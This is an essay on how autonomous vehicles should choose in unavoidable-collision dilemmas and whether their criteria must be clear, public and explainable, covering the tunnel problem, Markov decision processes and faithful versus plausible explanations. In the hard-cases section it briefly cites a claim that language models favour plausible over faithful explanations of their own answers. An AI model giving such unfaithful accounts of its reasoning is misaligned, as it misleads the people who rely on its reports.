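# Explainable ethical decision procedures for autonomous vehicles in dilemma situations

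## How an autonomous vehicle decides, and what a dilemma situation is

An autonomous vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least in some conditions, without human supervision. It may face a situation in which every available manoeuvre ends in a collision. The software then determines which road users are harmed. "Road user" here means anyone a manoeuvre may hurt, including the vehicle's own passengers. Philosophers and engineers have been asking how the software should choose in such a case. Part of that question is whether the choice must be explainable, meaning that it rests on criteria the people at risk can know beforehand and understand.

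A widely read example is the tunnel problem, from the philosopher Jason Millar's *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014). A car is carrying a passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child runs into the road, trips and lies in the middle of the lane. The car can go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. In a fuller version on a Carleton University web page, Millar adds that the car cannot brake in time, which rules out what most drivers would try first.

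Millar called this a modified trolley problem. In the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and the driver can steer it onto another track where it will kill one. Philosophers used the case to work out which principles lie behind our judgements about killing some people to save others. Millar kept the two bad outcomes but put one of the possible victims inside the vehicle and removed the driver, so what happens at the tunnel depends on software written beforehand. Millar therefore sees it as a design problem, which raises the question of who should decide how the car reacts as well as how it should react.

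People disagree about this case. Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) reported a reader poll in which 64% wanted the car to go straight on and 36% wanted it to swerve. We can infer little about the wider public from an online poll of a robotics site's readers, but the split suggests that there is no obvious answer for a manufacturer to build in.

### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

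Researchers usually divide driving into three levels, following a scheme that Michon proposed in 1985 for human drivers. As *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006) describes it, operational processes work the controls and keep the car stable, tactical processes govern safe interaction with other vehicles and the surroundings, and strategic processes are the level above both. Engineers have applied the scheme to software. A car taking someone to a railway station, for example, picks the route at the strategic level. When it comes up behind a cyclist, it chooses at the tactical level between overtaking now and waiting. It then steers and brakes at the operational level to carry out that choice.

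The tunnel problem belongs at the tactical level. By the time the child falls, the car already has its route, and the operational level only carries out a manoeuvre chosen by another part of the software. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) likewise assign dangerous situations to the tactical level, because its choices spread risk among the people nearby. They note that some systems do not follow the three-level structure because they plan "end to end", with a single program going from sensor data to driving commands.

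The tactical level's decisions must be translated into something the car can physically do. *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, by Dogan, Chatila and colleagues, lists speed, braking, steering movements and the time gap to the vehicle in front. An ethical principle can affect where the car goes only if someone can translate it into quantities like these.

### Markov decision processes

A common way to program the tactical level is to use a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of choosing step by step when actions may not go as planned. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (2020), de Moura, Chatila and colleagues present an MDP that they built for a simulated car as part of AVEthics, a French research project on the ethics of automated driving. Their model is simple enough to follow by hand.

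Suppose the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane street. The *state* describes the car at one instant, and de Moura and colleagues use five numbers for it: two for position and one each for direction, speed and steering angle. The state does not include other road users, such as the cyclist. The program predicts their movements separately and uses those predictions when it scores the result.

An *action* is what the car does for the next short interval. Each action combines one of three acceleration settings (slow down, hold speed, speed up) with one of five steering rates, so there are fifteen actions, including one that changes nothing.

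The *transition probability* is the chance that an action takes the car from one state to another. When the car steers outwards, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the intended position and 0.1 to each of the two neighbouring positions, one slightly too close to the cyclist and one slightly too wide. At either end of the steering range there is only one neighbouring position, so the probabilities are 0.9 for the intended position and 0.1 for the neighbour.

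The *reward* is a number that scores each step, higher for progress along the route and lower for breaking a traffic rule or coming too near someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pulling out earns 10 points if it goes to plan, 6 if the car swings wide and −20 if it passes too close. The expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6.6. Staying behind the cyclist always earns 4, so on this step alone the car should pull out.

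But an MDP also counts what comes next. Imagine an oncoming van, which makes the following step worth −5 to a car in the opposite lane and 0 to a car that stayed back. Later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, pulling out is worth 6.6 − 4.5 = 2.1 and staying back is still worth 4, so the car waits. The general form of this calculation is

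V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the best total the car can expect from state s onwards, R is the reward, P is the transition probability and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The program recalculates V for every state until the values settle, and then records which action achieved the maximum in each one. That record, with one action for every state, is the *policy*, and it is what the car follows.

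### What counts as a dilemma situation

De Moura and colleagues define a dilemma situation as a state in which every action available to the car leads to a collision. Evans and colleagues define it as one in which the vehicle *predicts* that all its actions lead to a collision. The second definition is more careful, because software can only act on a forecast, which may be wrong. The forecast may miss a way out or include one that does not exist.

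The definition also covers collisions that are still a moment away. An action may avoid a crash now but lead to a state in which every further action ends in one. The algorithm of de Moura and colleagues then propagates the later collision back to the earlier state and treats that state as critical too. It can do this only within the two seconds that each policy covers.

In one of their simulated runs, two pedestrians stepped into the road while another vehicle approached from about 80 metres away. The car swung into the opposite lane without having planned the manoeuvre to its end, reached a critical state there and hit the wall beyond the pavement. With one more planning step, it found a workable path, but total computing time rose from 60.1 to 802.4 seconds. Whether a car is in a dilemma situation therefore depends on its planner as well as on the road, and a car that plans too few steps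 ahead can drive itself into a dilemma it could have avoided by planning further.

The definition does not specify how likely a collision must be for an action to "cause an accident", so a manufacturer would have to set a threshold. It is unclear, for example, whether an action that ends in a collision one time in ten would count. The definition also covers collisions of any severity, even scraping a barrier, so a dilemma situation need not be a matter of life and death, although the ones people argue about nearly always are.

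*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety zone around the car, drawn to discourage any action after which braking in a straight line would no longer be enough to prevent a crash. Having someone inside that zone is dangerous, and the reward should reflect this. But if swerving would still prevent a crash, the car has a viable action left, so this is a near miss and not a dilemma situation.

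A conflict between a traffic rule and convenience is not a dilemma situation. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car can wait, which delays the passenger but hurts nobody. De Moura and colleagues exclude traffic violations from their definition because they want to study unavoidable collisions.

Evans and colleagues, writing in the same year, used a broader definition. They give the vehicle three duties (protect its passengers, protect other road users, and follow traffic regulations) and call for ethical deliberation when no action satisfies all three. The delivery van still does not qualify, since waiting breaks no duty. But suppose a child runs out and the car can avoid the child only by crossing the solid line. Every action then breaks a duty, so the case meets the broader definition even though the car can avoid a collision. For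 Evans and colleagues, avoiding harm to people comes first, and the car must then return to a safe state. Because the answer is so clear, I would not class this case with the tunnel, and the narrower definition separates the two.

Philosophers use the word "dilemma" even more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person in a moral dilemma ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, so she does wrong whatever she chooses. Neither requirement can override the other. Plato's example of a borrowed weapon whose owner has since lost his mind fails this condition, because protecting people from harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon when he asks for it. *Two types of moral dilemmas* (Vallentyne, 1989) Identifies the prohibition dilemma, in which no feasible action is permissible, and this is the type closest to a crash.

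A car is in a dilemma situation when it has no collision-free action, which may or may not also be a moral dilemma. If a car must either scrape a barrier at walking pace or run over a pedestrian, hardly anyone would find the choice difficult. The tunnel case is harder. Millar thinks such cases have no right answer that a designer could apply to everyone, and he takes this as a reason to let the passenger choose. But there may be a right answer that we don't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that not knowing which of two obligations prevails does not show that neither does. Some philosophers deny that there are any genuine moral dilemmas. They think someone who faces two equally strong requirements only has to meet one of them, and does no wrong by leaving the other unmet.

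Engineers can and must choose a criterion before that debate is settled, because the car will do something in every state. Even holding speed and direction is one of the fifteen actions. An engineer who doesn't choose a criterion still determines an outcome, but without knowing which one.

### Choosing before the event

A human driver at the tunnel would react in a split second. Dogan and colleagues cite research on drivers who could explain their decisions afterwards but had not thought in those terms at the time. An autonomous vehicle instead follows algorithms that people set in advance. Millar told Stokes (2014) in *The ethics of driverless cars* that the car "will be programmed to respond a certain way". An override button does not change this much because the passenger may have no time to react, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *The Tunnel Problem*.

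The choice is hypothetical in the sense that designers settle the response before anything has happened, when there is no particular child or passenger to think about. They write a conditional rule that specifies how the vehicle should choose if it predicts a collision whatever it does. They have to write this rule even if, as some critics expect, such events almost never occur.

Working out what the conditional should be and testing it both require cases. A thought experiment like the tunnel problem provides a very simple one, in which one choice is certain to kill the child and the other is certain to kill the passenger. This simplicity isolates the moral question but leaves out most of what the software would have to handle.

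Simulation can give the collisions in a dilemma speeds, masses and probabilities. De Moura and colleagues used the robot simulator WeBots to model a car that moves into the opposite lane to avoid two pedestrians. They then shifted an oncoming vehicle into its path in a single time step. The car can hit the vehicle, the pedestrians or the barriers at the edge of the road, and the researchers can replay the same instant under different criteria and compare what the car does. But they had to set up the dilemma by hand, and they assumed that the program has everyone's correct position. On a real street, it would have to rely on sensors that make mistakes.

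Dogan and colleagues warn that a vehicle cannot cope with situations its programmer did not anticipate, even if it includes a learning component. They lean towards reasoning from particular cases rather than from general principles, but admit that the two are hard to separate. They ask how a car could choose to hit a dog and spare a cyclist without the rule that a human life is worth more than a dog's. Since no set of cases will cover every situation, a vehicle that must handle unanticipated crashes seems to need some criterion general enough to apply to them.

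When Robohub asked its readers who should decide what the car does in the tunnel dilemma, close to half chose the passenger, a third chose lawmakers and only about 12% chose the car's designers. Millar told Stokes that many of those who chose lawmakers wanted standard behaviour so that people would know what to expect, which bears on whether the criterion should be public.

Official bodies have been more hesitant about the dilemma itself. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) discussed unavoidable accidents without making a specific recommendation about them, though it did want regulations to require appropriate design transparency for users and certification authorities. In a Delft doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that the field still lacks a unified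 framework linking human reasons to a vehicle's decisions in a way that others can see and evaluate. By what criteria should the vehicle choose when it cannot avoid a collision, and must the people it may harm be able to know and understand those criteria?

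## What it means for criteria to be clear, well known and explainable

A criterion here is whatever determines the vehicle's choice in a dilemma situation, whether that is a sentence, a formula or a very long table. It can meet three different requirements. It is *clear* if it gives a determinate answer once we fix the facts. It is *well known* if the people it may affect can learn it beforehand. It is *explainable* if someone can trace a particular decision back to it in terms that a lay person can follow.

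### A determinate answer

Many rules sound clearer than they are. Evans and colleagues describe a rule called the risk-averse altruist, under which a vehicle in a collision protects the road user whose claim to safety carries the greatest weight, so long as the risk to its passenger is not severe. This rule is clear once it states the weights and the limit above which a risk counts as severe. Until then, an engineer can't program it without making those choices. One engineer might set the limit at a 10% chance of a broken leg and another at a 10% chance of death, and in some crashes their cars would hit different people.

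A clear criterion also has to list the facts it uses. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) programmed Kant's test that a principle is acceptable only if everyone could act on it. Falsely promising to repay a loan fails, because lenders would stop lending if everyone did it. But the same principle restricted to people named John Doe passes, since lenders would hardly notice. Singh accepts that the system cannot yet work out which circumstances are morally relevant. A crash rule has a similar gap if it leaves open, for example, whether it matters that a pedestrian crossed on red.

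A criterion can be clear even when outcomes are uncertain. A rule based on expected harm uses the vehicle's predictions as inputs and gives one answer for each set of predictions. Two cars with the same rule may still act differently if only one has detected a cyclist.

### Two meanings of "well known"

In this report, a criterion is well known when pedestrians, passengers and other drivers can find out before any crash how the vehicles around them will choose. Some writers care more about the criterion's source, and want it to be based on an established moral theory or on law. Singh thinks automated ethics is more trustworthy the more closely it follows the philosophical literature. De Moura and colleagues likewise took the three rules they simulated from theories of justice, utility and equality.

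A rule can come from a respectable moral theory and still be unfamiliar to the public. For example, the egalitarian rule of de Moura and colleagues multiplies each road user's expected harm by a variance and adds up the results, which almost nobody crossing a street could know. A manufacturer could instead announce that its cars always swerve left when they have to hit something. Everyone could learn this rule in a minute, though no moral theory recommends it. Law does better on both counts, since legislatures publish statutes and drivers have to study the traffic code.

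Evans and colleagues prefer to match the rule to what the public already expects of a vehicle, which might let people guess it. But Robohub's readers disagreed over the tunnel problem, so many of them would have guessed wrong. They could not have checked with the manufacturers either. The French digital ethics committee (CNPEN) wrote in *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2022) that manufacturers do not publish details of how their systems work or what their limits are, which makes independent technical assessment difficult.

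### Transparency, interpretability, predictability and justification

Writers use "explainable" and related terms loosely. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It cites a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and says the literature has no single definition of the term. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. For dilemma situations, it helps to separate these terms.

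*Transparency* is the availability of information about how a system decides. Winfield and colleagues use a narrower definition, which also requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the decision and meaningful to the people it reaches. They treat explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. The first, wider definition is more useful here because it covers a company that publishes everything in a form nobody understands.

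*Interpretability* means that a trained person can follow how the inputs lead to the output by examining the mechanism itself. A short formula for total expected harm is interpretable to an engineer, but someone has to put it into ordinary words to make it explainable to a passenger.

*Predictability* means that people can forecast what the vehicle will do. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that has no coin slot and serves only the people its program selects. Customers don't know why they do or don't get a cup. After watching for long enough, people might notice that it serves young men and never old women, and they could then predict what it does without having it explained. Pedestrians will see too few dilemma situations to learn this way, so their forecasts would have to come from a published criterion.

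*Justification* means giving reasons to think the criterion is right. A rule that the car must always hit the oldest person could be clear, well known and explainable but still indefensible. Evans and colleagues consider programming a moral rule less of a problem than selecting one and justifying it to society. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) proposes a way for the vehicle to check whether its behaviour aligns with the reasons of the people concerned. A vehicle could pass this check even if its program did not use those reasons to choose the manoeuvre, so the check helps to justify the behaviour without explaining how the program arrived at it.

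### Before and after the event, and for whom

Winfield and colleagues distinguish questions about the general principles behind decisions from questions about a specific moment. In their example, the user of a care robot might ask "what would you do if I fell down?" or "why did you do that?" For a car, the first kind of question is about policy, and anyone can ask it before a crash. A good answer gives a general rule, such as "If the car cannot avoid a collision, it takes the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm." The second kind is about one decision, so the answer needs the facts of the case, including which manoeuvres the car considered and how much harm it predicted from each. A company that does not record these facts may be unable to explain a crash, even if it can explain the car's policy.

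The explanation of a crash also has to include the vehicle's mistakes. Suppose a car misclassified a pedestrian as a litter bin and hit her to avoid a cyclist. If the company told her family only that its cars minimise harm, it would describe its rule correctly but mislead them about what happened.

Whether an explanation is good depends on who wants it. An engineer needs variables and code to repair a fault. Accident investigators need a timeline and, ideally, details of the vehicle's internal decision process. Winfield and colleagues consider a flight-recorder function essential for this. A court has to interpret the investigators' findings. A passenger may want to know before getting in whether the car would ever sacrifice him, and a victim or her family will want to know why the car hit her.

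The draft standard sets separate requirements for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Victims have no category of their own and would usually count as bystanders or users. This report uses "explainable" to mean explainable to a lay person, because passengers and victims bear the harm and are the least able to read code. Experts can have a fuller account, but the short version should be a simplification of that same account.

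### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision. They illustrate the difference with a system that has a second component, which writes a text about each decision. Engineers train this component on explanations written by people, so it learns to produce similar text, which is not guaranteed to reflect what the system did.

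Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They imagine a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the computer's actual reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. It could also mislead a court deciding who is liable for a crash.

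People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully, because if they understood the system well enough to judge that, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers whose highlights look better and do better at their task, although the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the program decides.

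A better test is to remove the factor that the explanation cites and see whether the decision changes. If a company claims that its car swerved because of a cyclist, engineers can delete the cyclist from the recorded scene and run the planner again. If the car still swerves, that casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't refute it, since something else in the scene might have been enough to cause the same manoeuvre. When the explanation is itself a rule, engineers can also measure how often the rule gives the same decision as the vehicle. But two programs can agree on every test case and reach their decisions differently. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) similarly argues that existing tests of written explanations look only at a model's outputs, and so measure whether these are consistent with one another. *Enhancing Understanding of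 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex learned model, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree and accept that an explanation may be reliable for some types of input and not others. For a vehicle, this suggests the more modest goal of explanations that are reliable in dilemma situations, even if they are poor for ordinary lane changes.

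A decision is easier to explain accurately when a program computes it from a stated rule, because the rule helps produce the decision. Singh's system, for instance, uses a theorem prover that can list the facts behind each moral judgement. Singh contrasts it with Delphi, a neural network trained on human moral judgements. An early version of Delphi approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could determine why, because Delphi has no explicit theory behind its answers. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the label "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified. Engineers would have to check that the code implements the stated rule and that no other part of the software overrides it.

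Speith (2023), in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*, includes comprehensibility and fidelity among the criteria for a good explanation. The explainability condition also requires both. Someone must really be able to trace the decision to the criterion, and to do so in words that people understand.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a manufacturer's cars always minimise total expected harm using a precise formula, and only its engineers know this. The rule is clear but not well known. It is also explainable, because the engineers could use it to explain what a car did in any crash in a sentence or two.

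**A published table with a million entries.** The policy of a Markov decision process is in effect a table. Dividing the range of each of the five numbers in de Moura and colleagues' state into sixteen steps would give 16⁵ = 1,048,576 rows. If a company published such a table on its website, the table would be clear, since every row contains one action. It would not be well known, because nobody could learn that many rows. A victim could look up her row and find that the action at this position and speed was "steer left", but she already knew that. The table wouldn't explain why the car steered left, because it doesn't contain the rewards from which the engineers calculated it.

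**An announced coin toss.** De Moura and colleagues cite a proposal by Estivill-Castro that the vehicle use a mixed strategy, which means choosing its action at random with set probabilities. For example, a company might announce that its cars toss a fair coin when they must hit one of two people. Everyone can learn this rule, but it isn't clear in the sense defined above, because the facts on the road determine only the odds of each action. It is still explainable, because "the draw came up heads" is a true and complete account of why the car hit one person and spared the other. The company would have to keep a record of the draw, or nobody could check that a fair toss had decided the outcome.

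**A neural network whose weights are public** turns sensor readings into driving commands using those weights, which are numbers adjusted in training. If the network contains no random element, the same readings always produce the same command, so it is clear in a narrow sense. Like the table, it is public, but nobody can learn it. Winfield and colleagues cite neural networks as an example of systems where transparency can be very difficult to design. Publishing the weights lets investigators replay a crash and alter the inputs. They may find an explanation that way, but publication alone doesn't give them one.

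A neural network that makes crash decisions could be paired with a second component that writes a persuasive text after each crash, such as "The car protected the most vulnerable person." Goodall (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposed developing crash algorithms in three phases and included a natural-language requirement, which this system would satisfy on a loose reading. But the system isn't explainable unless the text faithfully describes how the network decided, and there is some reason to expect that it won't. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current language models favour plausible explanations of their own answers, and suggests that training on human feedback may be part of the cause. An unfaithful text could leave people worse off than having only the network's weights, because people who know they have no explanation will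 keep looking for one.

The instruction to "minimise harm" is easy to learn, but it leaves the choice open if harm is undefined. In one simulated run, de Moura and colleagues calculated expected harms for a car that could either hold its speed or speed up, steering hard in the same direction in both cases. Total expected harm over all road users was about 5.8 for holding speed and about 10.8 for speeding up, which meant hitting both pedestrians. Yet the egalitarian rule, which weights each harm by its variance, selected speeding up. The researchers also counted each vehicle once, however many people were inside, and suggested that future work use the probability of serious injury instead of data about deaths. An engineer could change any of these choices and still claim to be minimising harm. The company could cite the instruction after either manoeuvre, so citing it would not explain why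 the car chose one over the other.

| Case | Clear? | Well known? | Explainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule kept secret | Yes | No | Yes, if the company discloses it |
| Published table with a million entries | Yes | Public, but nobody can learn it | No |
| Announced coin toss | No, it settles only the odds | Yes | Yes, with a record of the toss |
| Neural network with public weights | Only in that the same inputs give the same output | Public, but nobody can learn it | No |
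| Neural network with a persuasive text | Only in that the same inputs give the same output | No | No, unless the text is faithful |
| "Minimise harm", harm undefined | No | Yes | No |

Being well known is independent of both clarity and explainability, since the secret rule is clear and explainable but not well known, while "minimise harm" is well known but neither clear nor explainable. Explainability is more closely tied to clarity. The million-entry table is clear and unexplainable, but the only unclear criterion that remains explainable is the coin toss. The result of the toss supplies the missing fact, whereas nothing supplies it when the wording is vague. An explainable criterion must therefore settle the decision once everything on record is considered, including the result of any random draw.

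Of the three conditions, explainability most needs an argument because it is the hardest to add later. A company can publish a secret rule or add a definition to a vague one. Neither step would make the table or the network explainable, since both are already public and determinate. Engineers would have to find a reliable way to recover the reasons for each decision or change how the vehicle decides.

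## The argument for requiring explainable criteria, and the objections to it

Making a vehicle's decisions explainable may cost its manufacturer money and may make the vehicle less capable, so the requirement needs a justification. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A decision in a dilemma situation distributes grave harm among people who did not agree to it.
2. Designers fix that decision in advance, whereas a human driver reacts by reflex.
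3. Anyone who fixes such a policy in advance owes the people it may harm reasons that they can examine.
4. Blame, compensation and correction after a crash all depend on reconstructing the decision.
5. Only criteria that are clear, well known and explainable meet these needs.

Therefore, the criteria for dilemma situations should be clear, well known and explainable.

The first two premises are factual, apart from the judgement that the harm is grave. The third is a moral claim. The fourth describes what blame, compensation and correction involve, which matters only if we ought to do these things. The fifth compares ways of achieving an end, so evidence could refute it. The conclusion also depends on an unstated moral premise, that the requirement's drawbacks are acceptable. If explainable cars killed ten times as many people as opaque ones, someone could accept all five premises and still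 reject the conclusion.

### Harm that people did not agree to

A pedestrian hit by a car has usually had no dealings with its manufacturer. A passenger's position is less clear, because getting into the car might count as accepting its rule. But she can accept only a rule she knows about, so a manufacturer that relies on her agreement has to tell her the rule first. The first premise doesn't cover minor collisions, such as scraping a barrier.

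The second premise contrasts designers with drivers. In the approach Evans and colleagues propose, human designers weigh rival principles and the vehicle acts on the one they chose. The contrast isn't perfect, because drivers also choose some risks beforehand, for instance when they set off tired or decide how much room to give cyclists, and the designers of a learned system may not know what criterion it will follow. But these designers still decide to put the system on the road, and they have months to study it first.

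### Why designers owe people reasons

Political philosophers have often argued that the rules people live under should be public. John Rawls wanted the members of a just society to know its basic principles and to know that everyone else accepts them too. Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible, according to a research group's notice of a new paper (MINT, *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*). These arguments could also apply to crash rules, which help determine who gets hurt on public roads even though they aren't laws.

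T. M. Scanlon's contractualism tests a moral principle by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. As Evans and colleagues explain, objections must be based on how the principle would affect particular individuals, not on the total amount of good or harm. In the tunnel case, the passenger could object to a rule that always sacrifices her, and the child could object to a rule that never sacrifices the passenger, so the designer would have to compare their objections.

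A designer could satisfy this test without publishing the rule, because the test concerns what people *could* reasonably reject, and the designer could work that out alone. The case for publishing is that designers make mistakes and have interests of their own. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that companies may have perverse incentives to design algorithms that discriminate between groups of road users. If the people at risk can't see the rule, they can't point out an objection that the designers missed or ignored.

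Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people who can't get an explanation for decisions about them lose what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to stand up for themselves. This includes having a say in the rules, adapting their behaviour to them and contesting mistakes. She gives the example of Washington, D.C., which introduced a computer model to evaluate teachers in 2009 and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

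These abilities are not equally useful on the road. A pedestrian will probably never face a dilemma situation, and if she did, she would have no time to adapt her behaviour to the car's rule. Having a say in the rule is more realistic, because the public can discuss it for years before a crash. People can also contest mistakes, though the person doing so will often be a relative of someone who died.

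To have a say, people need background as well as the rule itself. Vredenburgh imagines the US telecommunications regulator asking the public, without any background, whether internet providers should treat all data equally. Many people would not understand the question or know what to consider. A regulator that asked "Should cars minimise total expected harm?" would have the same problem unless it explained that such a car may sacrifice its passenger, and why someone might want that. Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to give the main reasons for a rule along with the rule, though these don't have to be reasons that every citizen should accept.

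Extending this argument to cars takes some work. Vredenburgh limits the right to unavoidable hierarchical institutions in which those at the top can impose duties on those below. Carmakers don't give orders to pedestrians, but pedestrians can't avoid other people's cars, and her main concern is decisions that seriously affect people who cannot escape them. When a procedure distributes serious harms, she would rule out opaque versions that leave people unable to understand how to conform to the rules. This strict prohibition does not automatically carry over to crashes, because the ability to conform is the one pedestrians can use least.

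*No right to an explanation* argues against the third premise. It claims that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, even on the basis of public reason, the idea that a state should justify its rules in terms its citizens can accept. Someone could agree and still defend the requirement for crashes, because a decision about who dies is a plausible exception to "most cases". The premise also doesn't depend on a right that each person can claim individually. Designers might instead have a duty to publish their reasons to everyone, much as a water company might have to publish its test results.

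### Blame, compensation and correction

Suppose a car hits a cyclist when it could have hit a parked lorry. Its decision rule may have ranked injury to the cyclist as less important than injury to the passenger, its camera may have missed the cyclist, or a programming error may have prevented it from applying the rule at all. These crashes could look identical to a bystander, but different people would be to blame and engineers would have to fix different things.

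The fourth premise is weakest when applied to compensation, because an insurance scheme could pay every victim without establishing fault or reconstructing the decision. It is strongest when applied to correcting errors. A driver's bad habit affects only the car he is driving, but a software error is present in every car that runs the software, so an error that engineers can't trace may recur across the fleet.

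Statistics might reveal some discrimination even without explanations. Lim and Taeihagh note that algorithms can learn correlations that lead a vehicle to put more risk on pedestrians of a certain age, gender or state of health. Such a pattern might be visible across many crashes, though not in any single one. Vredenburgh points out that US discrimination law relies on this method, requiring employers to justify their practices when their hiring shows a troubling pattern. However, dilemma crashes may be too rare for patterns to show up quickly.

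Evidence is also of limited use to people who can't interpret it. One of Vredenburgh's cases is Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom several employers rejected after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would probably have done nothing.

Vredenburgh thinks people can often catch errors if they know the general rule. In Australia, the government used an algorithm that assumed welfare claimants earned their income evenly over the year, so it wrongly accused people with seasonal work of owing money. Once campaigners publicised the method, claimants could correct these mistakes without knowing exactly how the algorithm had handled their case. But claimants already knew their own incomes, whereas a crash victim's family would also need the car's record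 of the crash.

The fifth premise treats all three properties as necessary, but publicity has a different basis from the other two. An investigator can reconstruct a crash from a clear rule that only the company and a regulator know. Publicity lets people examine the rule and object to it before it harms anyone. Without the duty to give them reasons, the argument would support only clear criteria that experts can explain on request. Germany's ethics commission thought that genuine dilemmas cannot be standardised, which would count against the clarity requirement in particular.

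### Human drivers cannot explain themselves either

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms hold them to a higher standard than they hold people. They review evidence that human decisions are opaque too. A judge's stated reasons may conceal the real ones, sometimes even from the judge, and nobody can inspect how a judge's brain weighs one factor against another. Hill opposes their argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* and states it as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent.

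Applied to cars, this is an objection to the premise that designers owe people reasons. If we forgive a driver who can't say why he swerved, it seems unfair to demand more of a car. But designers have time to think about how the car should respond, so a closer human counterpart is a hospital committee that writes rules for allocating ventilators. We would expect the committee to write down its reasons and be alarmed if it couldn't. One could also reject the second premise of the argument as Hill states it. If judges are as opaque as algorithms, perhaps both should be more transparent.

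Zerilli and colleagues think the standard of transparency for a decision should depend on its stakes, whether a human or an algorithm makes it. To the suggestion that algorithms need a higher standard because a single algorithm may affect millions of people, they reply that the same is true of a supreme court. A crash policy for a whole fleet resembles a supreme court ruling more than one driver's swerve, so on their view it should meet a demanding standard, and they might not object to requiring explanations for it.

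They oppose the demand to see an algorithm's inner workings. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we usually explain behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. For example, we can say that Mary stayed in on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. A stated criterion, such as "the car took the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm", gives an explanation at about this level and doesn't mention any code.

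A disagreement remains because Zerilli and colleagues also accept simplified models that approximate how a learned system decides. Such models may be enough when the system works properly, but after a malfunction, an account of what the car was supposed to do will not reveal the fault.

The double-standard objection weakens one argument for the requirement, the appeal to public unease about machines. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think opaque algorithms trouble people more than human decision-makers do because people mistakenly believe they understand how humans decide. If they are right, the unease is not good evidence of what designers owe anyone.

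### A safer system that nobody can explain

If an opaque driving system kills fewer people than an explainable one, requiring explanations would lead to more deaths. This is an objection to the argument's unstated premise about what is lost by requiring explanations. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients would have been worse off if their doctors had waited for an explanation.

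The objection that explainable systems would cause more deaths is stronger the more driving the requirement covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opaque cars would kill 1,000 people a year in one country, 20 of them in dilemma situations, and that explainable systems would cause 10% more deaths in every kind of situation. Requiring explainable systems for all driving would then cause 100 more deaths a year. Keeping the opaque system for ordinary driving and adding a stated rule that takes over only in dilemma situations would cause 2 more.

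| Design (invented numbers) | Deaths in ordinary crashes | Deaths in dilemma situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque throughout | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Explainable throughout | 1,078 | 22 | 1,100 |
| Opaque, with a stated rule for dilemma situations | 980 | 22 | 1,002 |

Requiring explanations for all driving would cause 100 additional deaths a year, compared with two if they were required only in dilemma situations. This mixed design assumes that the car recognises these situations reliably. If the rule sometimes took over when harm was still avoidable, and 30 people died a year as a result, the additional deaths would rise to 32. Explanations can also prevent deaths by helping engineers find faults. If they revealed a fault that would otherwise have killed five people a year, the mixed design with no false alarms would cause three fewer deaths a year than the opaque one.

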